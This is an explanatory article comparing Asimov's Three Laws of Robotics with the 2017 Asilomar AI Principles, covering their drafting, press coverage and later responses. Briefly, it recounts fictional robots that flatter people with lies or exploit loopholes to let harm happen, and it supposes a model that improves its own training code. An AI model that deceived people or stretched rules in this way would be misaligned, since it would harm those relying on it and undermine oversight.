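# The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles as successors to Asimov's laws: the press comparison and how well it holds

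## What are Asimov's Three Laws and the Asilomar AI Principles?

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave the robots in his science fiction. The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 guidelines for the development of artificial intelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation, published in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar, California. Journalists who covered the principles compared them with Asimov's laws, and some presented them as a replacement for the laws or an extension of them.

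### The Three Laws

Asimov first stated all three laws together in "Runaround", a short story in the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. Slightly shortened, they run:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

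The exceptions in the second and third laws rank the three laws in numerical order. A robot must refuse an order to attack someone, because the First Law outranks the Second. It apparently must obey an order to hold still while engineers take it apart, because obedience outranks self-preservation. Clarke (1993) draws that last conclusion in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part analysis of the stories for the magazine *IEEE Computer*.

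Asimov introduced the laws gradually. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appears alone in "Liar!", a story of May 1941. Asimov credited the full set to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, and to a conversation they had in December 1940, but Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's earliest robot stories. Asimov wanted such rules because he was tired of the plot that robot fiction of the time relied on, in which the robot destroys its creator. His own robots were, in a phrase that Clarke quotes, "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". The laws served as safety features, like those engineers fit to other dangerous machines.

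In the stories, manufacturers build the laws into practically every robot's "positronic brain", a fictional device made of platinum and iridium. The circuitry prevents a robot from choosing to disobey, and the thought of breaking a law should never even occur to it. Clarke points out that a novelist can simply declare the laws embedded, whereas a real designer would have to make sure that each robot complied.

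Asimov made sure the Three Laws did not always work as intended, because safe robots would make dull fiction. He later wrote, with some relief, that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws to provide the conflicts and uncertainties" he needed for new stories. In one story the trouble comes from a single word, when a human tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly" and the robot pulls with a robot's strength, bending the bar and ruining a control mechanism. In "Liar!" a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. In "Runaround" an order conflicts with the robot's own safety.

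Other plots come from altering the laws. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), ordinary robots keep "rescuing" people whose work briefly exposes them to harmless doses of gamma radiation. Officials therefore obtain robots whose First Law still forbids injuring a human but no longer requires preventing harm. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall because inaction is no longer forbidden. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac* describes the laws as matters of jurisprudence rather than science, and the stories as a lawyerly search for loopholes. That seems right, and it means the laws' failures were part of their purpose from early on.

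Asimov made his largest amendment in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), adding a "Zeroth Law" that ranks above the other three: a robot may not harm humanity, or through inaction allow humanity to come to harm. He had hinted at the idea in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where vast stationary machines slightly harm individuals for the good of everyone. The amendment fills a gap, since the original First Law would require a robot to protect one person even at the cost of the species. It also makes the robot's task far harder because, as a human character in the novel objects, one can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. Clarke adds that robots under the revised laws are more likely to become paternalistic, because they must now judge what is good for people in general.

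### How FLI drew up the principles

FLI was founded in 2014 and describes its work as steering powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its first AI conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. The Asilomar conference of 5–8 January 2017 was the follow-up. GeekWire noted that a famous meeting to define the limits of biotechnology took place at the same venue in 1975.

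The conference included people from outside computer science. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook spoke about human-level AI, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about happiness, and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union about policy. The conference page by Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists about 155 attendees, including those who missed the group photograph. The figure of over 1,000 attendees that appears in later academic writing must therefore be wrong. It may come from confusing attendees with the people who later signed the principles.

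The drafting began well before anyone arrived. Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the sequence:

1. The organisers reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology.
2. They looked for overlaps and simplifications, and boiled the list down to a set of draft principles.
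3. They surveyed the attendees in advance, asking for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily in response.
4. At the conference, small breakout groups discussed the revised draft. They proposed new principles, reworded old ones and in several cases produced rival versions of the same principle.
5. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle, and kept only what at least 90% of participants supported.

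Twenty-three principles met that threshold. Much of their content was not new, and FLI did not intend it to be. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that the exercise was something like a meta-analysis. He said that Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had all published their own proposals, and somebody needed to consolidate them.

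The 90% figure measures support for the principles' wording, and people can support the same wording for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and agreed with principle 19, on not assuming upper limits to what AI can do. But he said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he worried more about job losses. Francesca Rossi of IBM would have widened principle 10, on value alignment, to cover systems that only advise a human decision-maker. Such a high threshold probably favours general wording, since every added detail gives somebody a reason to vote no. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organisers, did not see this as a defect and told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret the call for "beneficial intelligence" in many ways.

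The organisers hoped the Asilomar principles would provide material for vigorous discussion and "aspirational goals" for the use of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). They did not present the list as a code with penalties.

### What the principles contain

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups its principles into three categories. The principles are numbered but not ranked, and the text includes no rule for which takes precedence when two conflict.

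**Research issues (1–5).** Principle 1 sets the goal of research as beneficial rather than "undirected" intelligence. Under principle 2, whoever invests in AI should also fund research on keeping it beneficial. FLI's examples of unsolved questions for that research include how to make future systems robust enough to do what people want without malfunctioning or being hacked, and which values AI should have. Principle 3 concerns exchange between researchers and policy-makers, and principle 4 calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. Under principle 5, teams building AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Lin thought a shared culture was a worthy aim but an immense challenge, because AI lacks the common training, licence and professional identity that architects and doctors have.

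**Ethics and values (6–18).** This is the largest group, and four of its principles matter most for the comparison with Asimov.

- Principle 6, safety: AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, and verifiably so "where applicable and feasible".
- Principle 10, value alignment: designers should build highly autonomous systems in such a way that people can be assured that the systems' goals and behaviour will match human values throughout their operation.
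- Principle 11, human values: the design and operation of AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity.
- Principle 16, human control: humans should choose whether to delegate a decision to an AI system, and how, in pursuit of objectives that humans have chosen.

Principles 10 and 11 are easy to confuse, and Gizmodo quoted the text of principle 11 under "Value Alignment", the title of principle 10. Principle 10 concerns whether a system's goals reliably match human values, while principle 11 names some of the ideals that AI has to respect. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, explained that the match matters because robots will not revolt but will try to optimise whatever people tell them to, so people need to ask for the world they actually want. Principle 16, "Human Control", is looser than its title suggests, because it allows people to hand over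 a decision entirely if they choose to.

The rest of the group covers finding out why a system caused harm, explaining automated decisions in court, the moral responsibility of designers, personal data, sharing benefits and wealth, respecting the civic processes that a healthy society depends on, and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

**Longer-term issues (19–23).** These principles concern AI far more capable than any that existed in 2017. Besides the caution about upper limits that troubled Weld, they include a general statement (principle 20) that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and should be planned for accordingly. Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation "commensurate" with a risk's expected impact, especially if the risk is catastrophic or existential. Lin questioned the word "commensurate", which could refer to a disaster's probability,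 the damage it would do, or the product of the two. These can lead to different conclusions when an enormous loss is very unlikely.

Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It is one of only three principles that use the word "must", along with principle 21 and principle 13, which covers personal data and liberty. Nearly all the others use "should". Under principle 23, superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, should be developed only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit all of humanity rather than a single state or organisation.

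### Publication and signatures

FLI's page for the principles is now dated 11 August 2017, which is misleading. Cuthbertson's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warn of artificial intelligence arms race* (2017) reported on 31 January that FLI had published them on Monday, 30 January. On the same day, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures. The August date may record a later revision of the page.

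The number of signatories has grown over time. Gizmodo's early report counted nearly 2,300, including 880 AI or robotics researchers. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were among the supporters. An older tally, still on FLI's page, lists 1,200 such researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in all, while the counter at the top of the page stood at 5,720 in 2026. Anyone can sign, so the total reflects general support as much as expert opinion.

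## What did the 2017 coverage say?

Press coverage began as soon as FLI published the principles on 30 January 2017, and within a week several writers had connected them with Asimov. Some presented the list as a replacement for the Three Laws, and others as a longer version of them or an improvement on an outdated standard. One treated it as groundwork for laws that robots might need later. Several outlets covered the principles without mentioning Asimov. These articles are only examples of the coverage, so they do not show how common each comparison was.

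### Replacing or extending the Three Laws

Griffin (2017), a futurist who runs an advisory firm, made the plainest claim that the principles replaced Asimov's laws, in *So long Asimov's Laws, say hello to the 23 Laws of Robotics*, published on 6 February. He wrote that many people regarded the Three Laws as the obvious rules for "today's mechanical men", partly because they are so simple, but that life, law and technology are more complicated. He then printed both lists. His one reservation was that human researchers might abide by the new principles while AI systems might not take them "to heart". That worry only makes sense if the principles are instructions to machines, as the Three Laws are. Griffin also seems to have thought that Asimov wrote a book called the *Handbook of Robotics, 56th Edition, 2058 AD*, which is a fictional manual that Asimov gave as the source of the laws.

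Futurism's *World’s Top Experts Have Created a “Law of Robotics”* makes the comparison only in its headline and never names Asimov. Its first subheading raises the question of whether we are "Gearing Up for SkyNet", a reference to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. The article instead compares the principles to *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of guidelines from IEEE. The line under the headline says the principles "will govern our AI", a much stronger claim than FLI made in calling them "aspirational goals".

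The headline of New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* suggests that the principles replace the Three Laws, but the text describes the full list as "an extended version" of them, which would mean keeping the original laws and adding to them. The article does not resolve this difference or compare any individual principle with any individual law. It goes on to cover research culture, personal data, robot rights in the European Union and the "big red button" that DeepMind researchers had discussed for interrupting a misbehaving machine.

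The *Indian Express* published a more considered version of the extension claim on 5 February. In *AI Rules*, a column subtitled "From Three to Twenty Three", Mohan (2017) wrote that Asimov's rules were sensible but perhaps inadequate for the 21st century. He thought it might not be too soon to "revisit and revise the Asimov commands", and said the group at Asilomar had done precisely that. FLI's account of the drafting does not support this, because the organisers started from existing reports on AI. Mohan's summary of the Three Laws also omits the exception in the Second Law, since he has robots "always obey human command".

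Mohan, an analyst of Indian foreign policy, called the new list "much too idealistic and vague", though he still thought it a significant reflection on the challenges of robotics and machine learning. He expected technology optimists to dismiss it as a "Luddite manifesto", others to complain that nobody can define "human values", and lawyers to point out that nobody can enforce it. He used Asimov as a familiar way into his main subject, which was India's silence on AI after nearly seven decades of taking an early part in global debates about technology.

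### Were the Three Laws a "cornerstone"?

In *Newsweek* on 31 January, Cuthbertson wrote that for decades the Three Laws "were a cornerstone for the ethical development of robots" and AI. He said ethicists had come to see them as a good starting point but too simplistic, and he cited a 2009 paper in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, without naming it, as suggesting that more sophisticated computers needed better guidelines. He presented the Asilomar principles as meeting that need and called them "far more detailed" than Asimov's rules, although FLI described them as "by no means comprehensive".

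The unnamed paper is almost certainly *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* by Weng, Chen and Sun (2009), which appeared in that journal in that year and discusses the Three Laws. It proposes a legal framework for robots that would work with some autonomy among people, in places such as homes and nursing homes. It is more critical of Asimov's laws than the *Newsweek* paraphrase suggests. Weng and colleagues doubt that a model based on the Three Laws "can ever be a suitable foundation" for ensuring robot safety. They did not think that the laws had once been adequate and had since fallen behind the technology.

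Two of them explained why in an article on the science news site PhysOrg, *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (2009). Chen said that the laws' ambiguity leaves the responsibilities of developers, owners and governments unclear. Weng added that a novelist could easily use ordinary legal language in a plot. Real robots would have to handle what the three researchers call "open texture", meaning that a word has a core definition but how it applies depends on the circumstances. The article also reported that most robotics specialists at the time shared their doubts about the laws.

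Some evidence supports Cuthbertson. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a paper on the limits of controlling very capable AI, likewise describes the Three Laws as the archetypal guidelines for containing dangerous machines for decades, though it calls the assumptions behind them flawed. Some engineers took the laws as a design goal. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, the roboticist Robin Murphy complained about graduate students who wanted to build robots that met them. She also recalled a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it was actually avoiding heat sources, including people's body heat.

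That anecdote shows how far the laws were from working engineering. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), a press release about the alternative laws Murphy wrote with the engineer David Woods, described Asimov's laws as iconic among engineers and a frequent starting point for discussion. But it noted that engineers were still struggling to give robots basic vision and language. A robot must be able to recognise people reliably to follow a rule against injuring them.

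So "cornerstone" fairly describes how people talked about robot ethics, but it wrongly suggests that engineers built robots around the laws. Chesterman (2023), writing on the regulation of AI, describes them better, as a staple of the literature but "more of a cultural touchstone than serious scientific proposal". People still talk about the laws, and *Between Fear and Desire, the Monster Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that rapid progress in AI has set off serious debate about adopting them in reality.

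### Rules for developers first

Gizmodo opened its report by saying that Asimov predicted people would one day have to program robots with laws to protect themselves from their own creations. Before that day comes, according to the report, people need rules to make sure they develop AI responsibly, and the Asilomar principles are such rules.

According to this article, the principles do not succeed the Three Laws, because the two sets of rules do different jobs at different times. A future robot might still need something like Asimov's laws even if every developer kept to all 23 principles. Of the 2017 articles that mention Asimov, this one makes the most modest claim and is the only one that clearly separates rules for the people who build AI from rules built into the machine. Its weakness is that it treats a plot device as a forecast.

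### Coverage that used other comparisons

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not suggest the comparison, at least in its main accounts of the drafting. Its page on the process does not mention Asimov, and the only reference to fiction there is a passing mention of Skynet by Dan Weld. FLI has evidently revised the page since January 2017, because it now describes the principles as among the most influential of their kind. But FLI's newsletter of 2 February 2017, which quotes the organisers' original wording at some length, does not mention Asimov either.

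Many journalists referred to *Terminator*. Grebey's article for the website Inverse, *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*, began with the film and ended with the hope of "preventing the rise of Skynet". Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, began with a program's recent victory over four professional poker players and asked how people could keep AI from going rogue like Skynet. ScienceAlert's *Experts Have Come Up With 23 Guidelines to Avoid an AI Apocalypse* referred only to science fiction in general. Its writer liked the principles and added, "let's just hope the robots are listening", a joke that wrongly treats robots as the principles' audience, much as Griffin did.

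The comics site Bleeding Cool credited the Inverse article as the source for its own piece, *3 Rules Were Good Enough For Isaac Asminov…*, which opens with Asimov instead of *Terminator* and misspells his name throughout. The piece recites the Three Laws and says that technology has now advanced far enough for people to create "similar rules" for AI. It also notes that the conference does not seem to have invited any science fiction writers.

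Griffin's article is probably based on the Inverse article too. He lists only Wikipedia and FLI as sources, but his article has a very similar sentence about people who have seen *Terminator*, the same counts of signatories (892 researchers and 1,445 others) and the same misprint in principle 15, where "AI" has an extra letter. If this is right, two of the articles that compare the principles with Asimov's laws are rewrites of one that doesn't, and their writers added the comparison. The two articles would then be weak evidence that writers arrived at the idea independently.

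The comparison outlasted the news coverage. The American Museum of Natural History holds an annual debate in Asimov's memory, and the 2018 debate was about AI. The museum's *Revisiting Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* introduced the event by asking whether it was time to update the laws, then cited the 23 principles. The connection was hard to avoid at an event named after Asimov, and one of the panellists, Max Tegmark, was the president of FLI.

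### The 1975 precedent

GeekWire preferred to compare the conference with the 1975 biotechnology meeting at Asilomar. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) made the same comparison, describing the AI conference as "a similar discussion" to the one the geneticists had. This comparison is stronger than the one with Asimov, because both groups were researchers writing rules for their own field.

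*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) begins the history in 1972, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. DNA combined from different sources is called recombinant DNA. Scientists and members of the public worried about what such hybrids might do. In 1974 a committee under Berg published an open letter calling for a halt to the research until scientists understood the hazards better. Researchers complied, making it the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

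The famous conference followed in February 1975. Over four days, 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, worked out the conditions on which research could resume. The central idea was containment, through physical barriers around the new organisms and biological ones, such as strains too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines that recombinant DNA researchers had to follow to receive its funding.

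Like the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, the 2017 meeting brought together invited specialists to agree on guidance for a technology they were developing themselves, before governments had settled the rules. Asimov's laws, by contrast, had one author and one editor and governed imaginary machines. But the 2017 meeting lacked the features that gave the 1975 meeting its force. No moratorium preceded it, and no funding agency was ready to adopt its list. FLI did not call for a pause until March 2023, when it quoted principle 20 in asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The 2017 principles also had a far wider scope, since the biologists had confined themselves largely to laboratory safety, a subject they knew well.

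Blue and Hogan think that both meetings set a bad example because technical experts chose which questions were open for discussion and left the public to react to the answers. Participants in 1975 focused on whether the research could be done safely and paid much less attention to what it was for and who should decide. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, which many of the 1975 organisers attended, participants agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined the case for scientists governing themselves. Berg, who took part in the 1975 meeting, warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field it "will simply be too late". By that standard, AI was poorly suited to the model in 2017, when companies such as Google and Facebook already did much of the leading research.

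The charge that participation was narrow seems right. A speaker from the American Civil Liberties Union took part, but by invitation, and Blue and Hogan list prominent critics of the industry who did not take part, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini. They also complain that the conference dwelt on existential risk and "doomsday speculations" at the expense of present harms. That complaint fits the published list less well, since only five of the 23 principles are in the longer-term group.

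### Etzioni's three rules

Later in 2017 somebody did set out to update Asimov. Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *The New York Times* of 1 September, proposed three rules that he said were "inspired by, yet develop further" the Three Laws. Oren Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He rejected Elon Musk's view of AI as an existential threat and opposed slowing research, on the grounds that China would overtake the United States, but he wanted governments to regulate what AI systems do in practice. As they appear in The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a Kansas newspaper's reprint, his rules are:

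1. An AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator.
2. An AI system must clearly disclose that it is not human.
3. An AI system may not keep or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from the source of that information.

The first rule is meant to stop people from using "My A.I. did it" as an excuse. Etzioni illustrated the second with Jill Watson, a software teaching assistant that Georgia Tech students mistook for a person in 2016. The third responds to devices such as smart speakers and toys, which pick up a great deal of private conversation.

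Etzioni explained his starting point a month later in a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017). He said that people had written relatively little about preventing harmful uses of AI, so "one almost naturally goes to Asimov's Three Laws". He admired the laws but found them impractical, because a computer can't tell what counts as harm. If he asked a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive, he said, it might delete a dataset that took years to assemble, along with every copy of a funding proposal. Avoiding that takes common sense, which he said no machine of the time had.

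Etzioni's rules keep little of Asimov's laws beyond their number, three, and their form as commands to an AI system. They include no general ban on harm, no duty to obey and no duty of self-preservation, and he did not rank them. The website Robohub nevertheless presented them as an update of Asimov's laws in *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI* (2017). *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) proposes widening Etzioni's first rule to subject AI systems to all the laws that apply to humans. It calls Asimov's own laws "mostly unnecessary or ill advised" once established law and additions like Etzioni's are in place.

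## How far does the comparison fit the two texts?

If the Asilomar principles are successors to the Three Laws or extend them, the two lists should be similar in whom they address, what they require, how they settle conflicts and what makes anyone follow them. Their requirements are the most similar, but even those match only loosely.

### Whom the rules address

Each of the Three Laws has a robot as its subject and is a rule that the robot itself must follow. None of the 23 principles is an order to a machine, but some require AI systems to have certain properties, and a reader could easily mistake those principles for rules that the machine must follow.

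The table below classes a principle as concerning systems if somebody could check it by examining an AI system and the controls around it, and as concerning people if checking it requires knowing what researchers, firms, states or society have done. Six principles concern systems and the other 17 concern people.

| What one would examine | Principles |
|---|---|
| AI systems | 6 safety, 7 failure transparency, 8 judicial transparency, 10 value alignment, 11 human values, 22 recursive self-improvement |
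| Researchers, developers and their funders | 1 research goal, 2 research funding, 3 science-policy link, 4 research culture, 5 race avoidance, 9 responsibility, 19 capability caution |
| Firms, states or society at large | 12 personal privacy, 13 liberty and privacy, 14 shared benefit, 15 shared prosperity, 16 human control, 17 non-subversion, 18 AI arms race, 20 importance, 21 risks, 23 common good |

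Some of these placements are debatable. Principle 13 forbids applying AI to personal data in ways that unreasonably curtail liberty. An auditor could learn something about compliance from the software, but the same face-recognition program might be harmless in a phone and oppressive when used by police. Under Principle 14, AI should benefit as many people as possible, which depends on price and access as well as on the product. Principle 17 is about the power that comes with controlling advanced AI, so it applies mainly to whoever holds that power, although someone could also build a system to manipulate elections. Even if all three moved into the top row, it would hold only nine of the 23 principles. Principle 22 could just as well move out of that row, since people impose the "strict safety and control measures" it requires.

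Even the principles in the top row are not rules for the system itself to follow. If a highly autonomous system acts against human values, its designers have failed to meet principle 10, whereas a robot that struck someone would itself have broken the First Law.

The principles are also vague about who must act, whereas Asimov's laws are clear. Principle 5 names "teams developing AI systems" and principle 9 names designers and builders, but principle 16 refers only to "humans" and principle 19 only to "we". Principle 15 calls for prosperity to be shared broadly without naming who should share it.

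### What the rules require

The First Law corresponds best to principles 6, 10 and 11, on safety, value alignment and human values. Principle 10 covers more than the First Law, because a system can act against people's values without injuring anybody. But no principle matches the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot from allowing a human to come to harm through inaction, so a system could satisfy principle 6 without ever rescuing anyone.

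The First Law is also much stricter about killing, since a robot that obeyed it could not serve as a weapon. Principle 18 is only a call to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, so a country could build such weapons outside a race without violating it. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, had already called the First Law an anachronism because armies were arming robots.

The Second Law has a rough counterpart in principle 16, on human control, but the principle applies earlier. The Second Law takes effect once somebody has given an order, while principle 16 concerns the choice of whether to hand a decision to a machine. Anthony Aguirre gave Gizmodo an everyday example. A mudslide had trapped him in a motionless traffic jam for an hour while Google Maps kept showing a 48-minute trip, so he ignored the app and drove home by a roundabout route. The app had done what he asked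 all along, but he took back the decision about the route.

The Second Law also treats every human alike, so a robot must obey a stranger as readily as its owner unless doing so would hurt someone. Murphy and Woods wanted a robot to respond to people according to their roles. It might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. Principle 16 does not specify which humans should be in charge either, though under principle 6 systems should be secure.

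Nothing in the Asilomar principles corresponds to the Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself. Self-preservation made sense for Asimov's robots, which were costly machines, and Murphy and Woods thought it made sense for real robots too. They noted that even the inexpensive Roomba vacuum detects stairs, while many expensive commercial robots could not fully protect themselves. The nearest Asilomar principle, 22, runs counter to the Third Law by treating a system's ability to copy itself as a danger.

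Principles 21 and 23 resemble the Zeroth Law of 1985, from Asimov's later fiction, because they concern catastrophic risk and the good of all humanity. But the Zeroth Law leaves robots to judge what harms humanity, whereas principle 23 has developers follow "widely shared ethical ideals". Most of the other principles, such as those on research funding, court decisions and personal data, have no equivalent in Asimov's laws. New Atlas' phrase "an extended version" doesn't fit, because the Asilomar list drops one of the original laws and turns another into a different rule.

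### How the two lists handle a conflict

Asimov ranked his laws, and the ranking settles most conflicts between them. It does not settle conflicts within a law, as when a robot can save only one of two people. The Asilomar principles have no ranking, which matters because they conflict in realistic cases.

Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest model can improve its own training code, while a rival laboratory is only weeks behind. Under the Three Laws, only the model has duties. It must obey an order to improve the code, since editing a program does no immediate harm to anyone, and it must also obey an order to stop. With the Zeroth Law added, the model would also have to judge whether a more capable successor endangers humanity, and refuse to improve the code if so. But the laws don't cover whether the engineers should give the order, whom they should tell, or how they should deal with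 the rival.

The Asilomar principles do cover those decisions. Under principle 5, the two laboratories should cooperate on safety, and principles 21 and 22 require planning and strict controls. But principle 22 applies to systems "designed to" improve themselves, and this laboratory discovered the ability rather than designing it. Read literally, the principle requires strict controls only once the laboratory decides to use the ability, which FLI presumably did not intend.

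Principle 4, which calls for trust and transparency among researchers, creates a harder problem. If the laboratory publishes its finding, the rival may copy the technique and the race speeds up. If it keeps quiet, the two can hardly cooperate under principle 5, because the rival does not know there is anything to cooperate about. Sharing the warning while withholding the method seems sensible, but nothing in the list favours it over full disclosure or full secrecy. Principles 21 and 22 use "must" while principles 4 and 5 use "should", but nothing in the text indicates that this difference gives 21 and 22 precedence.

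A real conflict of this kind appeared in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit evaluator, see internal evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Holding back such evidence may slow a race, but it also protects a commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

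### What happens to people who break the rules

The Asilomar principles impose no penalty on a laboratory that ignores them. Gizmodo wrote in its first report that developers could violate the recommendations and "face no consequences", and that the list had no provision for enforcement or updating.

At the other extreme, a robot in Asimov's stories cannot choose to break the Three Laws. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, points out that a law in the ordinary sense is a command that the state enforces, while Asimov's rules limited what robots could do "rather than specifying what they should", so they are not law in that sense either. Neither list comes with enforcement, but only the Asilomar principles would need it, because people can ignore them.

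In reply to Gizmodo, Patrick Lin said that norms shape behaviour even "without the teeth of legal punishment". His example was the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States never signed it but, he said, complied anyway, because the prospect of global condemnation was enough of a deterrent "so far". In November 2024, however, the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. Gizmodo suggested that a company making unprecedented profits from a dangerous system might put up with the condemnation. Lin is surely right that norms have some force, but his example suggests that they are weakest when breaking them becomes most useful.

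According to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the state "unanimously adopted legislation" in support of the principles on 30 August 2018. The term "legislation" overstates what was passed. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) is a concurrent resolution, ACR 215, in which the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. It otherwise only directs a clerk to send copies to the member who wrote it, and it places no duty on any developer or state agency. The institute acknowledged in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

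A nearly identical resolution followed in 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), described the principles as just as relevant as in 2017, though "not legally binding", and recorded no registered supporters or opponents. The resolution died after reaching a Senate committee that August. Its text, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), gives the number of signatories as 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The total, 5,720, is the same as on FLI's page in 2026, so it seems that in mid-2023 either people stopped signing or FLI stopped counting signatures.

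By 2025 FLI was asking for more than voluntary restraint. On 22 October, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on an FLI statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Principle 23 had allowed superintelligence so long as it served shared ideals and all of humanity, whereas the new statement sets conditions that must be met before anyone builds it. A prohibition would also have to be enforced, presumably by governments.

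Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both documents, described the change more mildly. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release for the statement, quotes him as saying that the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement is a petition, with no more legal force than the principles had. But FLI would hardly have called for a prohibition if it thought principle 23 was enough.

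### The case for a line of descent

The best argument for the Asimov comparison is that the Asilomar principles belong to a family of documents that began as replies to Asimov. A reply can be related to the text it answers even when the two differ this much.

The roboticist Alan Winfield listed that family in order of publication in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018). He put the Three Laws first because Asimov "undoubtedly established the principle" that principles should govern robots, and because many later authors drafted theirs "as a direct response" to his. Winfield helped write one of the later sets, so he was well placed to know whether that one was a response. He did not say which of the others were, and he listed the Asilomar principles without specifically linking them to Asimov.

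Murphy and Woods responded explicitly to Asimov with three alternative laws. They objected that he made the robot responsible for safety, although in law a robot is a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable. They wrote that after an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it. Their first law therefore forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The other two are still worded as requirements on the robot. It must respond to people as their roles demand, and it must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that control can pass smoothly to others. But Murphy and Woods explained these as requirements on how people build robots, so the duties in all three laws fall on humans.

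In September 2010, a British group drew up five rules addressed to humans instead of robots, at a workshop organised by two research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). In *Principles of robotics*, which formally published the rules, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) considered Asimov's laws unworkable. Their main objection was that the laws treat robots "as if they were people", when the proper subjects of any law are the humans who design and use them. They called their own rules a set for "robotics (not robots)". The fifth rule requires that somebody be identifiable as legally responsible for each robot, and the group suggested a register like the one Britain keeps for cars. The Asilomar principles contain no comparably practical provision on who is responsible for a system. Asimov's influence is still visible in the "0th" rule, about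 the positive potential of robots, that the group had at one stage.

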